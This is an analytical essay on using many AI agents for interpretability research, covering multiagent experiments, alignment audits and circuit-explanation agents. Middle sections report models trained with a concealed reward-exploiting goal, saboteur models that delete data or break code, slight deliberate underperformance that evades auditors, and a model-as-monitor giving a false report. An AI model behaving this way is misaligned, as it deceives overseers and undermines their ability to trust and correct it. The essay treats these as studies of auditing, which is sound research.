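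Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a small test of this kind of loss. Groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or in buying a property. The facts that all four agents held favoured the worse option, but further facts held by individual agents were enough to show that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time over 400 episodes. Groups of other models picked it between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

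The experiment is good evidence that agents that merge their knowledge by talking can lose facts that one reader would have used. It is weaker evidence that one reader must do the synthesis, since the strongest model lost far less than the others. The comparison also favors the single agent, because its facts fitted easily into its context. A million labels of 15 words each would total 15 million words, which may be too many for one reader to take in.

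### Teams on divisible and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the study that *SPD-RAG* cites, compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. It now covers 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The models worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task and checks what comes back. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The study matched compute, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

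On tasks for financial analysts, single agents scored 0.349 on average and centralised teams scored 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. One agent could search company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Even the independent teams gained 57%, so much of the benefit came without any comparison of the answers.

The results were the reverse on PlanCraft, which tests planning in Minecraft. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one task, an agent has to look up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stones in place and craft the wall. A single agent did this in three turns. The teams gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used much of their budget on messages about the task.

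The contrast fits the idea that short spans suit teams and long spans don't, but the study supports this less firmly than the two results suggest. Kim and colleagues score the complexity of each kind of task, and the score is intended to capture how much the task's steps depend on one another. Finance and PlanCraft score almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite results to how well the tasks decompose, which they illustrate with records of what the agents did.

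Their statistical model of performance also explains only a little over a third of the variation between configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full model does better at choosing between teams, and picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. None of the six sets of tasks involves interpretability, and no team had more than four agents.

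The study didn't measure speedup either, so a team that scores lower on PlanCraft for the same total effort might still finish earlier. The PlanCraft results add to Amdahl's law by showing that dividing a sequential task can make the outcome worse.

*SPD-RAG* cites error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, but Kim and colleagues define this factor as the extra work caused by coordination failures, and they estimate it from the tokens in the agents' records. It doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, and single agents failed 53%. The larger factor also did not help to predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures. On this evidence, a laboratory that leaves its labelling agents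 uncoordinated might expect somewhat more errors and perhaps a lot of wasted effort, but it has no reason to expect a great many wrong labels.

Findings from a search for software vulnerabilities are easy to merge because they form a list, and joining two lists loses nothing. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search, and asked them to review one another's finds. A separate agent decided which finds were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. The swarm used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, but within the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per find. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so a laboratory would benefit from running both methods and joining the results.

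Writing one program together is harder, since each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. Anthropic also had swarms build a game over 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on shared files. Interpretability agents could avoid conflicts by each describing a separate part of the model, but their findings would still have to be combined into one account.

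### Many investigators and one hidden goal

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has goals that its developers did not intend. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model for auditors to practise on. They made up 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and trained their model on documents describing these flaws. Two of the supposed flaws were that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of producing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this goal when questioned.

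Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model and its training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The game requires some synthesis, because chocolate in an unlikely recipe is a local finding, while the hidden goal is a global hypothesis that covers it and dozens of other oddities. This is an easy version of the problem, because the training data contains documents that describe the flaws outright.

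In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same problem. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. The researchers noticed it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so they ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent pool the findings. The success rate rose to 42%.

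Here extra copies helped with a task well beyond labelling. What they contributed depends on the number of runs in a pool. The researchers' announcement gives it only as "many", and the report's wording, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, is "multiple investigations". The number matters because a pool gets more tries at the answer. If each run succeeds with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

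1 − 0.87ⁿ.

An outer agent that only chose among the runs' answers would also have to recognise the right one. The last column shows how often it would have had to do this to reach 42%.

| Runs in the pool | At least one run finds the goal | Right answer recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | impossible by choosing alone |
| 4 | 43% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 75% | 56% |
| 20 | 94% | 45% |

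If each pool had four runs, the outer agent recognised the right answer almost every time a run had found it, but if each had ten, it missed nearly half of the right answers that were available. With three or fewer, it must sometimes have worked out the goal from runs that had all failed, which would be synthesis in the full sense. It may have done this with larger pools too, in which case it recognised complete answers less often than the table implies. VentureBeat gives the single-run rate as 10 to 13%, and at 10% a pool would need about five runs to reach 42% just by choosing among the runs' answers. Blind spots that the copies share don't affect this calculation, because all the runs investigate the same model from the same starting point and the 13% already reflects them.

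The researchers also used this same game while developing the agent, so both success rates might be higher than the agent would achieve on a problem not used in its development.

The search for the answer can be done in parallel, so the elapsed time is that of one investigation plus the time the outer agent takes to read the results. With 33 runs, the chance that at least one of them finds the answer would be about 99%. Beyond that point, nearly all the remaining failures would come from not recognising the answer.

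Later work gives some reason to think recognition is difficult. Anthropic built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, to test which tools help an auditing agent. Some tools found the relevant evidence but did not improve the agent's results. Agents used these tools too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to infer the right hypothesis from it.

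The forum post *How good are slop vestigators* describes a related weakness. It tested agents on the logs of an obscure German wiki that a swarm of AI agents had used as a message board. Each agent had up to two hours to work out what had happened and report it in at most 3,000 words. The score depended on how much of a human investigation's findings the report covered and how well its opening summary told the story. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it left out things it had found. When asked for 5,000 words instead, it covered 6 percentage points more of the findings, twice the next-largest improvement among the models tested this way. (The 3,000-word limit was tight, since the human report contained about 5,000 words of prose.) An agent that merges reports also has to choose what to leave out, and in staged merging it has to do so in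 every round.

Giving a single agent more time, and so a longer chain of steps, did not always produce a better account in that test. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 29% with ten minutes to 48.6% with two hours, but Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes.

### Evidence lost in the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored and summarised each one, and wrote an overall report with average scores. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide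 which models were saboteurs.

The auditor's own report and averages exposed one saboteur out of three. Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless versions.

The automated auditor's report missed the two saboteurs, even though its summaries and scores for single transcripts almost always picked up the sabotage. That evidence was lost when the auditor combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained more ordinary misbehaviour. As an invented example, if 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is too close to 2 to stand out. Bowman looked up the transcripts with the highest scores and read some of them.

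That is partly a better rule for merging. Agents could each pass on their ten highest-scoring transcripts, and the ten highest overall would be the same whatever order the agents combined them in. A laboratory could put this rule in the auditor's instructions without needing extra human time. The rest was Bowman's judgement about how much weight to give some alarming transcripts that the harmless versions also produced, including one in which the model was acting as a monitor and gave a clearly false report. The researchers think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less than any of the five.

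Passing on the highest scores works when a single transcript is enough to reveal sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only ever underperforms slightly to be harder to catch, because each lapse would look like an honest mistake. An auditor might then have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which the researchers have not seen their automated auditors do effectively. The merged summary should keep the average in this case, because a list of the ten worst transcripts could miss the sabotage completely. Whoever chooses the merging rule therefore needs some idea of what kind of saboteur to look for.

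## Forming a hypothesis about the whole model

An auditor's idea of what kind of saboteur to look for is already a hypothesis about the model, and no rule for merging reports will produce it.

### Summaries, groupings and hypotheses

As an invented example, suppose agents have drawn attribution graphs for 200 sums like 36+59. A summary of the graphs might be that 190 have features for the last digit and 185 have features for the rough size. A grouping puts features that play the same role together, so "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" both go under "last digit". The global hypothesis is that the model adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

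Anyone can check the summary by recounting, and the grouping by seeing whether its members behave alike on those 200 sums. The hypothesis, however, can fail on sums nobody has looked at. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so knowing the last digit determines the answer only if the estimate is off by less than five. A rough estimate of 36+59 can be that close, but an estimate of 48,236+17,459 would have to be extremely precise. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the model either gets the middle digits of long sums wrong or has some further mechanism for them. None of the 200 graphs contains this prediction, and a few experiments could refute it.

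The findings also fit more than one hypothesis. For example, the same graphs would fit a model that estimates only when the numbers are small and carries digits when they are large. A hundred agents could propose a hundred such hypotheses at the same time, since none needs to see another's proposal first. But testing and revising any one hypothesis is still sequential, as it is for a label.

### When more findings did not help

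Psychologists faced this problem decades ago. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1973) commented on the papers from a symposium on experimental psychology. He admired them, but wrote that half of him was "half distressed and half confused". Psychologists were discovering dozens of effects and asking a two-answer question about each, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell doubted that a long list of answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind, however good the experiments were.

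Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models of how a person performs a task, explain everything about one complex task such as chess, or write one program that performs many tasks. All three force psychologists to fit the findings together, because a program won't run with a piece missing. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), Newell later devoted much of his attention to the third remedy and worked on his general program, Soar, until his death in 1992.

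That history supports the premise that synthesis still has to be done after the local work is finished, but it is weaker support for the premise that synthesis is serial. Several groups could have built rival programs at the same time, and the trouble Newell described came partly from laboratories choosing their questions separately.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a system whose workings were already known. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For example, they removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games.

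Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would match the experiment but be misleading, because the chip has no part designed for Donkey Kong. The transistor is more likely part of some basic operation, such as adding, that this game happened to need. Jonas and Kording had plenty of data, since they could record every transistor at every moment. Their analyses found real structure in the chip's activity but didn't show how the chip processes information.

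A thousand agents could have removed the transistors in parallel and arrived at the same misleading label sooner. An engineer who suspected that the chip had registers and an adder could have used the same simulation to look for them. But language models may be less tidy inside than a chip that people designed, so they may not have parts that a researcher could hypothesize and look for in the same way.

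### Grouping the features of a graph

Some of the work of turning a list of labels into a hypothesis has been easy to automate. A researcher can take one to two hours to group the features of one attribution graph into supernodes by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this grouping in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*.

GPT-5 mini first writes a description of each feature, much as in the labelling pipelines, and then groups the descriptions in three phases. In the first, it reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output and proposes named groups. In the second, it goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. In the third, it merges groups that mean the same thing in this prompt, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced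 features. It also sees the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, and uses them to decide how fine the groups should be. For the question about the state containing Dallas, it might group the surrounding states together but keep Texas separate.

A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. The larger graph needs 13 rounds of grouping if each batch waits for the one before it. This sequence is short, and separate graphs can be processed in parallel.

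To check the quality, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs from Google's Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model reads a description of a supernode and picks which of ten features belongs to it. In the other, it picks which five of ten passages activate the supernode's features.

| Who grouped the features | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature picked | Correct passages picked |
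|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test is probably biased toward the automated groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by reading feature descriptions, and in the test a language model has to match descriptions of the same kind. People also use the rest of the graph, so they may have had good reasons for groupings that look odd from the descriptions alone. People and GPT-5 mini did about equally well on the passage test.

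The next trial used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with another country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the supernode made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely.

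But the researchers knew what they were looking for. A program searched the supernode names for the right state or country, and people had already proposed in earlier work that the model finds the state before the capital. The result also depends on which parts of the model the researchers chose beforehand to describe. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on Gemma's neurons instead of its features, it grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features, and the Vermont supernode disappeared for the question about Burlington.

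### Good groups that miss the mechanism

The pipeline did much worse at finding a mechanism for addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums, which produced 1,885 supernodes, and had a language model sort the supernodes' names. About 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29% to producing a number. Only 12, less than 1%, described a mechanism. Yet the scores on 20 of these graphs were 87% for the feature test and 70% for the passage test. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

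The comparison with the known mechanism is a little unfair. The evidence for separate paths for rough size and last digit came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma 2 2B may add differently. Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, so the next token in the two graphs that Patel and colleagues show is the first digit of the answer (5 for 114+405 and 1 for 60+90). An exact last digit helps little in choosing the first. A rough estimate should help, but neither graph has a supernode for one.

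A more likely cause is that GPT-5 mini gets each feature's description but not the feature's layer, its position in the prompt or which other features it influences. A set of digit features becomes an adding mechanism only through the connections between them. The instructions may make this worse, because GPT-5 mini is told to use everyday names of at most five words and to dissolve groups that describe patterns of tokens. "Texas" fits those instructions better than "adds the last digits and ignores the rest" does.

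ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built, groups features by what they do instead. It gives each feature two lists of numbers for each prompt. One shows how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation, and the other shows how much the feature raised or lowered each likely next token. For any two features, let A be the similarity of their input lists and C the similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean,

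similarity = 2AC / (A + C),

or zero if A and C are both zero. Two features with A = 0.9 and C = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. Features that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore stay apart. ADAG averages the similarity over the prompts where both features appear and uses a standard clustering method to split them into groups.

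With 16 groups on the questions about capitals, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for K-means, a common clustering method, applied to the raw lists. ADAG's measurements also cover effects that a description based on nearby text can miss. Arora and colleagues found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron activated.

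In a third method, Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, a language model writes variations on the original prompt. Fixed rules then group features by how their activations change across the variations.

All these methods need a person to decide beforehand what counts as playing the same role. Patel and colleagues wrote long instructions for GPT-5 mini, Arora and colleagues chose the similarity formula and set the number of groups by hand, and Birardi and Paulo wrote rules. But people can make most of these decisions once and reuse them on any number of graphs, so grouping looks like a small serial step followed by a lot of parallel work.

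### Searching a thousand graphs

Once grouping is cheap, a laboratory can look through graphs without knowing what it hopes to find. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages and had the pipeline annotate a graph for each. At 5 cents a graph, this would cost about $50, while annotating them by hand could take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph on several criteria, including whether it had a hidden intermediate concept, several competing answers or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs, read those themselves and found two interesting.

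One came from the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The passage doesn't mention water, but many features for rivers and streams were active, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The other came from a passage about a film. The passage stopped after "Academy Award for Best", and the next word was "Animated". Its graph had separate supernodes for several award categories, as if the model were preparing more than one continuation.

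The search left people only 10 of the 1,000 graphs to read. Nobody read the other 990, so how much it missed is unknown. The rating instructions also used earlier discoveries as examples, including the unstated Texas step in the Dallas question and the parallel paths used for addition. GPT-5.4 might therefore recognise similar cases more easily than a new kind of mechanism, although two of the rating criteria allowed for unexpected findings.

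Neither graph is a hypothesis about the whole model yet, but the river example suggests one, perhaps that Gemma often computes what kind of thing it will name before it starts writing the name. To test that, someone would have to choose other passages where the hypothesis predicts particular features, then suppress those features to see whether the continuation changes. Agents could run those tests in parallel, but first someone has to recognise that the river features are worth generalising from and decide how far to generalise.

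### Agents that explain a circuit

Explaining a whole circuit requires more synthesis than naming a supernode. Nobody knows the right explanation for most circuits in real models, so it is hard to tell how well an agent has done. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Other researchers had written a program for each network and trained the network to follow its steps, so the program shows what each component is for. For example, in a network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, one component detects each x and another calculates the fraction.

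The HyVE agent studies one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposed role, HyVE proposes another, up to three per component. After the last component, it describes what the whole circuit does.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE identified the whole circuit's task correctly 83% of the time, but its descriptions of the components scored only 0.59 out of 1. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the gap is still strange if HyVE worked out the task from those descriptions. It also sees examples of inputs and outputs, which are often enough to guess the task. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, on 31 of the circuits. Claude Code identified the task equally often, although it intervened on the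 network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. An agent can therefore correctly identify what a circuit computes without knowing how the circuit computes it.

The stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than proposing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that nearly all the hypotheses from the three proprietary models followed from HyVE's observations. A hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, so these ratings don't show that the models had good ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 93%, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. Many of the code failures were ordinary programming mistakes, and Khan and colleagues think better helper software would prevent some of them. Without the testing stage, Gemini's accuracy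 on the circuit's task fell from 83% to 69%.

The ranking changed on a real model. For a circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best component descriptions for the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with it. This is only one circuit, but it is a reason not to judge an agent by its results on small artificial networks.

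*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines a different weakness of tests on circuits that people have already explained, which is that the agent may remember the published explanation. Its agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the components of six published circuits and appeared competitive with the experts. But without any experiments, Claude could list from memory the components and roles of one of these circuits, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To see whether the agent had relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, and then it fell substantially. The agent was evidently using the experiments, but memory may have helped it when the results were only partly scrambled.

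The experts' answers weren't always reliable either. They described one component as attending to the previous token, but in a wider check on 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent careful enough to disagree with the experts here would lose marks.

The agent explains each component separately, then Claude sorts the components into groups by reading the explanations, without further experiments. To judge these groups without relying on experts, the researchers swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. If the model's output hardly changes, the two heads probably do the same job. From these swaps they calculated a score between −1 and 1 that is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the largest circuit, with 64 heads, the experts' groups scored 0.17, random groups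 −0.24 and the agent's groups −0.13 on average. The agent's groups for this circuit lacked most of what the experts had seen in it.

The agent's results varied widely from run to run. In three of the five circuits where the researchers tried the swap test, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts'. A laboratory could run the agent many times and keep the highest-scoring grouping, which would add little to the elapsed time. The score would show which heads belong together but not what they do.

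### A theory of belief from Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to automate this kind of research. A person gives the system a topic, and a coordinating program passes the work through four agents in turn. The first searches about 13,000 studies on how AI models work and 43 million papers from other fields, then proposes hypotheses. The second designs and runs experiments, drawing on a library of 32 methods. The third checks the data and repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models. The fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment and sends the work back. People set the objectives and the criteria for success, and can step in at any stage.

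The agents in a single run must work in sequence, because each needs the previous one's output. But a laboratory could start many runs on different topics and test several models at once within a run.

Wang and colleagues compared Mechanist's hypotheses with those of Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist. Each system wrote ten hypotheses in each of four areas, starting from requests as broad as improving the safety of language models. Mechanist's received the best ratings for novelty, impact and testability, but GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge. Three human experts rated how reliably each system tested claims from 16 published papers it wasn't allowed to read. Mechanist again came first, scoring between 83% and 92% on the four aspects they rated. The evidence that Mechanist tests hypotheses well is therefore stronger than the evidence that it chooses good ones. None of the ratings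 show how many of its hypotheses were true.

Mechanist's theory of belief is closer to a global hypothesis than anything the other systems here produced. Earlier research had found that language models confuse facts with what people believe. For example, a prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. Mechanist proposed that separate attention heads handle the two questions and interfere with each other.

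Mechanist looked for these heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model. One head, L4.H1 (head 1 in layer 4), mattered most for reporting what James thinks, and three others were among the most important for stating the fact. Mechanist then removed them by setting their output to zero. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Heads removed | Correct on what James thinks | Correct on the fact | Perplexity |
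|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| L4.H1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| L7.H5, L9.H1 and L12.H1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

Each question had two possible answers, the fact and the stated belief. Without L4.H1, the model gave the fact about two thirds of the time when asked what James thinks. Without the other three heads, it answered 79% of the questions about reality with James's belief. Removing random heads changed little, and the small rise in perplexity suggests the model was otherwise mostly intact. The separation isn't perfect, since removing L4.H1 also lowered accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.71.

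To check whether the theory held for more than one model, Mechanist tested it on eight open models from three families. In seven of them, it found a single head that was important for reporting someone's belief. The heads for stating the fact were harder to isolate in larger models. Three heads were enough in the smaller models where Mechanist could find them, but Qwen 2.5 3B took nine, and Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B took 25, which makes the theory much less specific for those models. The theory could easily fail for far larger commercial models, whose internal components Mechanist couldn't examine.

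Mechanist also used the theory to improve the models. A small classifier predicted which kind of question the model was answering, and the system strengthened the matching heads. On statements it had not used to find the heads, accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. But the largest gain came in Pythia-410M, the one open model where Mechanist could not cleanly locate the heads. The method can evidently help where the theory has the least support, so the gains are only weak evidence about whether the theory is right.

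A simpler hypothesis fits the table equally well. Both kinds of question follow a sentence that mentions Los Angeles, which is the right answer when the question is what James thinks. When the question is about reality, the right answer is a city the prompt doesn't mention. L4.H1 might just copy an answer that appeared earlier, while the other three heads suppress the copying. Removing L4.H1 would then make the model give the fact more often, and removing the others would make it repeat Los Angeles, even if the model doesn't treat beliefs separately.

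The three kinds of prompt that Mechanist used can't distinguish between these hypotheses, but a different prompt could. For example, a prompt could mention that James once lived in Los Angeles, without giving him any belief about the final, and then ask where the final is. If the three heads deal with beliefs, removing them should barely change the answer. If they restrain copying, removing them should make the model start answering "Los Angeles".

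## Reconciling explanations that conflict

Mechanist's theory of belief and the simpler copying hypothesis fit the same results, but a test on one new prompt could distinguish them. Other conflicts are harder to settle, and some pairs of explanations pass every test researchers normally use.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two explanations may describe the same thing in different words. For example, one agent might label a feature "whole numbers ending in 5" and another might label it "odd multiples of five", but both labels cover the same numbers.

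Explanations may also describe a model at different levels of detail. "The model adds the two numbers" and "the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit" can both be true, since the second describes a way of adding.

When two accounts conflict, sometimes one contains an error, as the experts' description of the previous-token component did in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. In other cases both fit the evidence equally well, as the two accounts of belief do so far.

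| Kind of conflict | What would settle it | Can agents share the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for one thing | A translation between the accounts | Checking a translation is quick, but finding it may take one good idea |
| Two levels of detail | Showing that the detailed account is a way of carrying out the general one | As for a translation |
| An error in one account | Repeating the measurements | Yes |
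| Two accounts that fit equally well | An experiment on which they disagree or, failing that, a decision about what the explanation is for | Yes for experiments, but somebody has to make the decision |

Researchers can seldom tell which kind of conflict they are facing just by reading the two reports. A laboratory with many agents doesn't have to know in advance, because some agents can repeat the measurements while others look for a translation between the two explanations or an experiment that would decide between them. But failing to find a translation doesn't prove that none exists.

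Small networks trained on arithmetic are a good practical example, because several teams have explained the same kinds of network in different ways.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With the numbers 0 to 11, the count returns to 0 after 11, so 3 + 4 and 9 + 10 both equal 7. Neel Nanda and others found that one small network did this kind of addition by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, they would be 30 degrees apart, with 3 at 90 degrees and 4 at 120.

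In their account, now known as the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. Here that gives 210 degrees, the position of 7. The network then gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest:

clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

The right answer, 7, scores 1, and its neighbours 6 and 8 score 0.87.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm in similar networks whose simplified attention could not multiply the two inputs together, which the clock requires. These networks average the two points instead. On the 12-number circle, 3 is at (0, 1) and 4 is at (−0.5, 0.87), so their average is (−0.25, 0.93), which lies at 105 degrees, halfway between the two numbers. The average of 9 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, at 285 degrees. The average of every pair that adds up to 7 lies on the line through the centre that joins these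 two directions, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the average. The regions closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

The score has an extra factor, equal to the distance of the average from the centre:

pizza score = |cos(30° × (a − b)/2)| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

This distance depends on a − b, so a pizza network is more confident about some sums than others.

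| Numbers | Right answer | Distance of average from centre | Lead over next-best answer, clock | Lead over next-best answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 and 7 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which doesn't indicate the answer. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, no two of which are exactly opposite, and their networks also used several circles with different spacings to compensate for one another's weak spots. When the researchers restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

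They identified the algorithm partly by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on a − b. It did in the network with simplified attention, where the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might well have been satisfied with 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same problem with artificial data, where each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores produced by the other. A better test is how much more variance the pizza formula explains once the clock formula is included. It explains another 19 percentage points for artificial pizza scores, but almost nothing more for the networks trained in that study.

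Each account applies to its own network, so the accounts don't contradict each other. But together they conflict with universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task learn similar mechanisms. If the clock and pizza algorithms are really different, an explanation of one small network may not apply to a similar network trained on the same task.

### A template that covers both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to defend universality with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying numbers from their remainders. For example, 3 + 4 leaves 1 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 4. Only one number below 12, 7, leaves both remainders, so they are enough to identify the answer.

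Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that share a remainder. A neuron can pick out a coset if its activation follows a wave that repeats every three or four numbers. But the theorem applies only when the total is a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, such as 3 × 4, and 59 is prime. Networks trained with 59 numbers use waves whose cycles don't fit evenly into that total. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers near the peaks of such a wave an approximate coset.

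A single wave leaves several answers plausible, but a second wave can rule out most of them. In the 12-number case, suppose both waves peak at 7, and one completes a single cycle over the 12 numbers while the other completes five.

| Candidate answer | 7 | 6 or 8 | 5 or 9 | 4 or 10 | 3 or 11 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Five cycles | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
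| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

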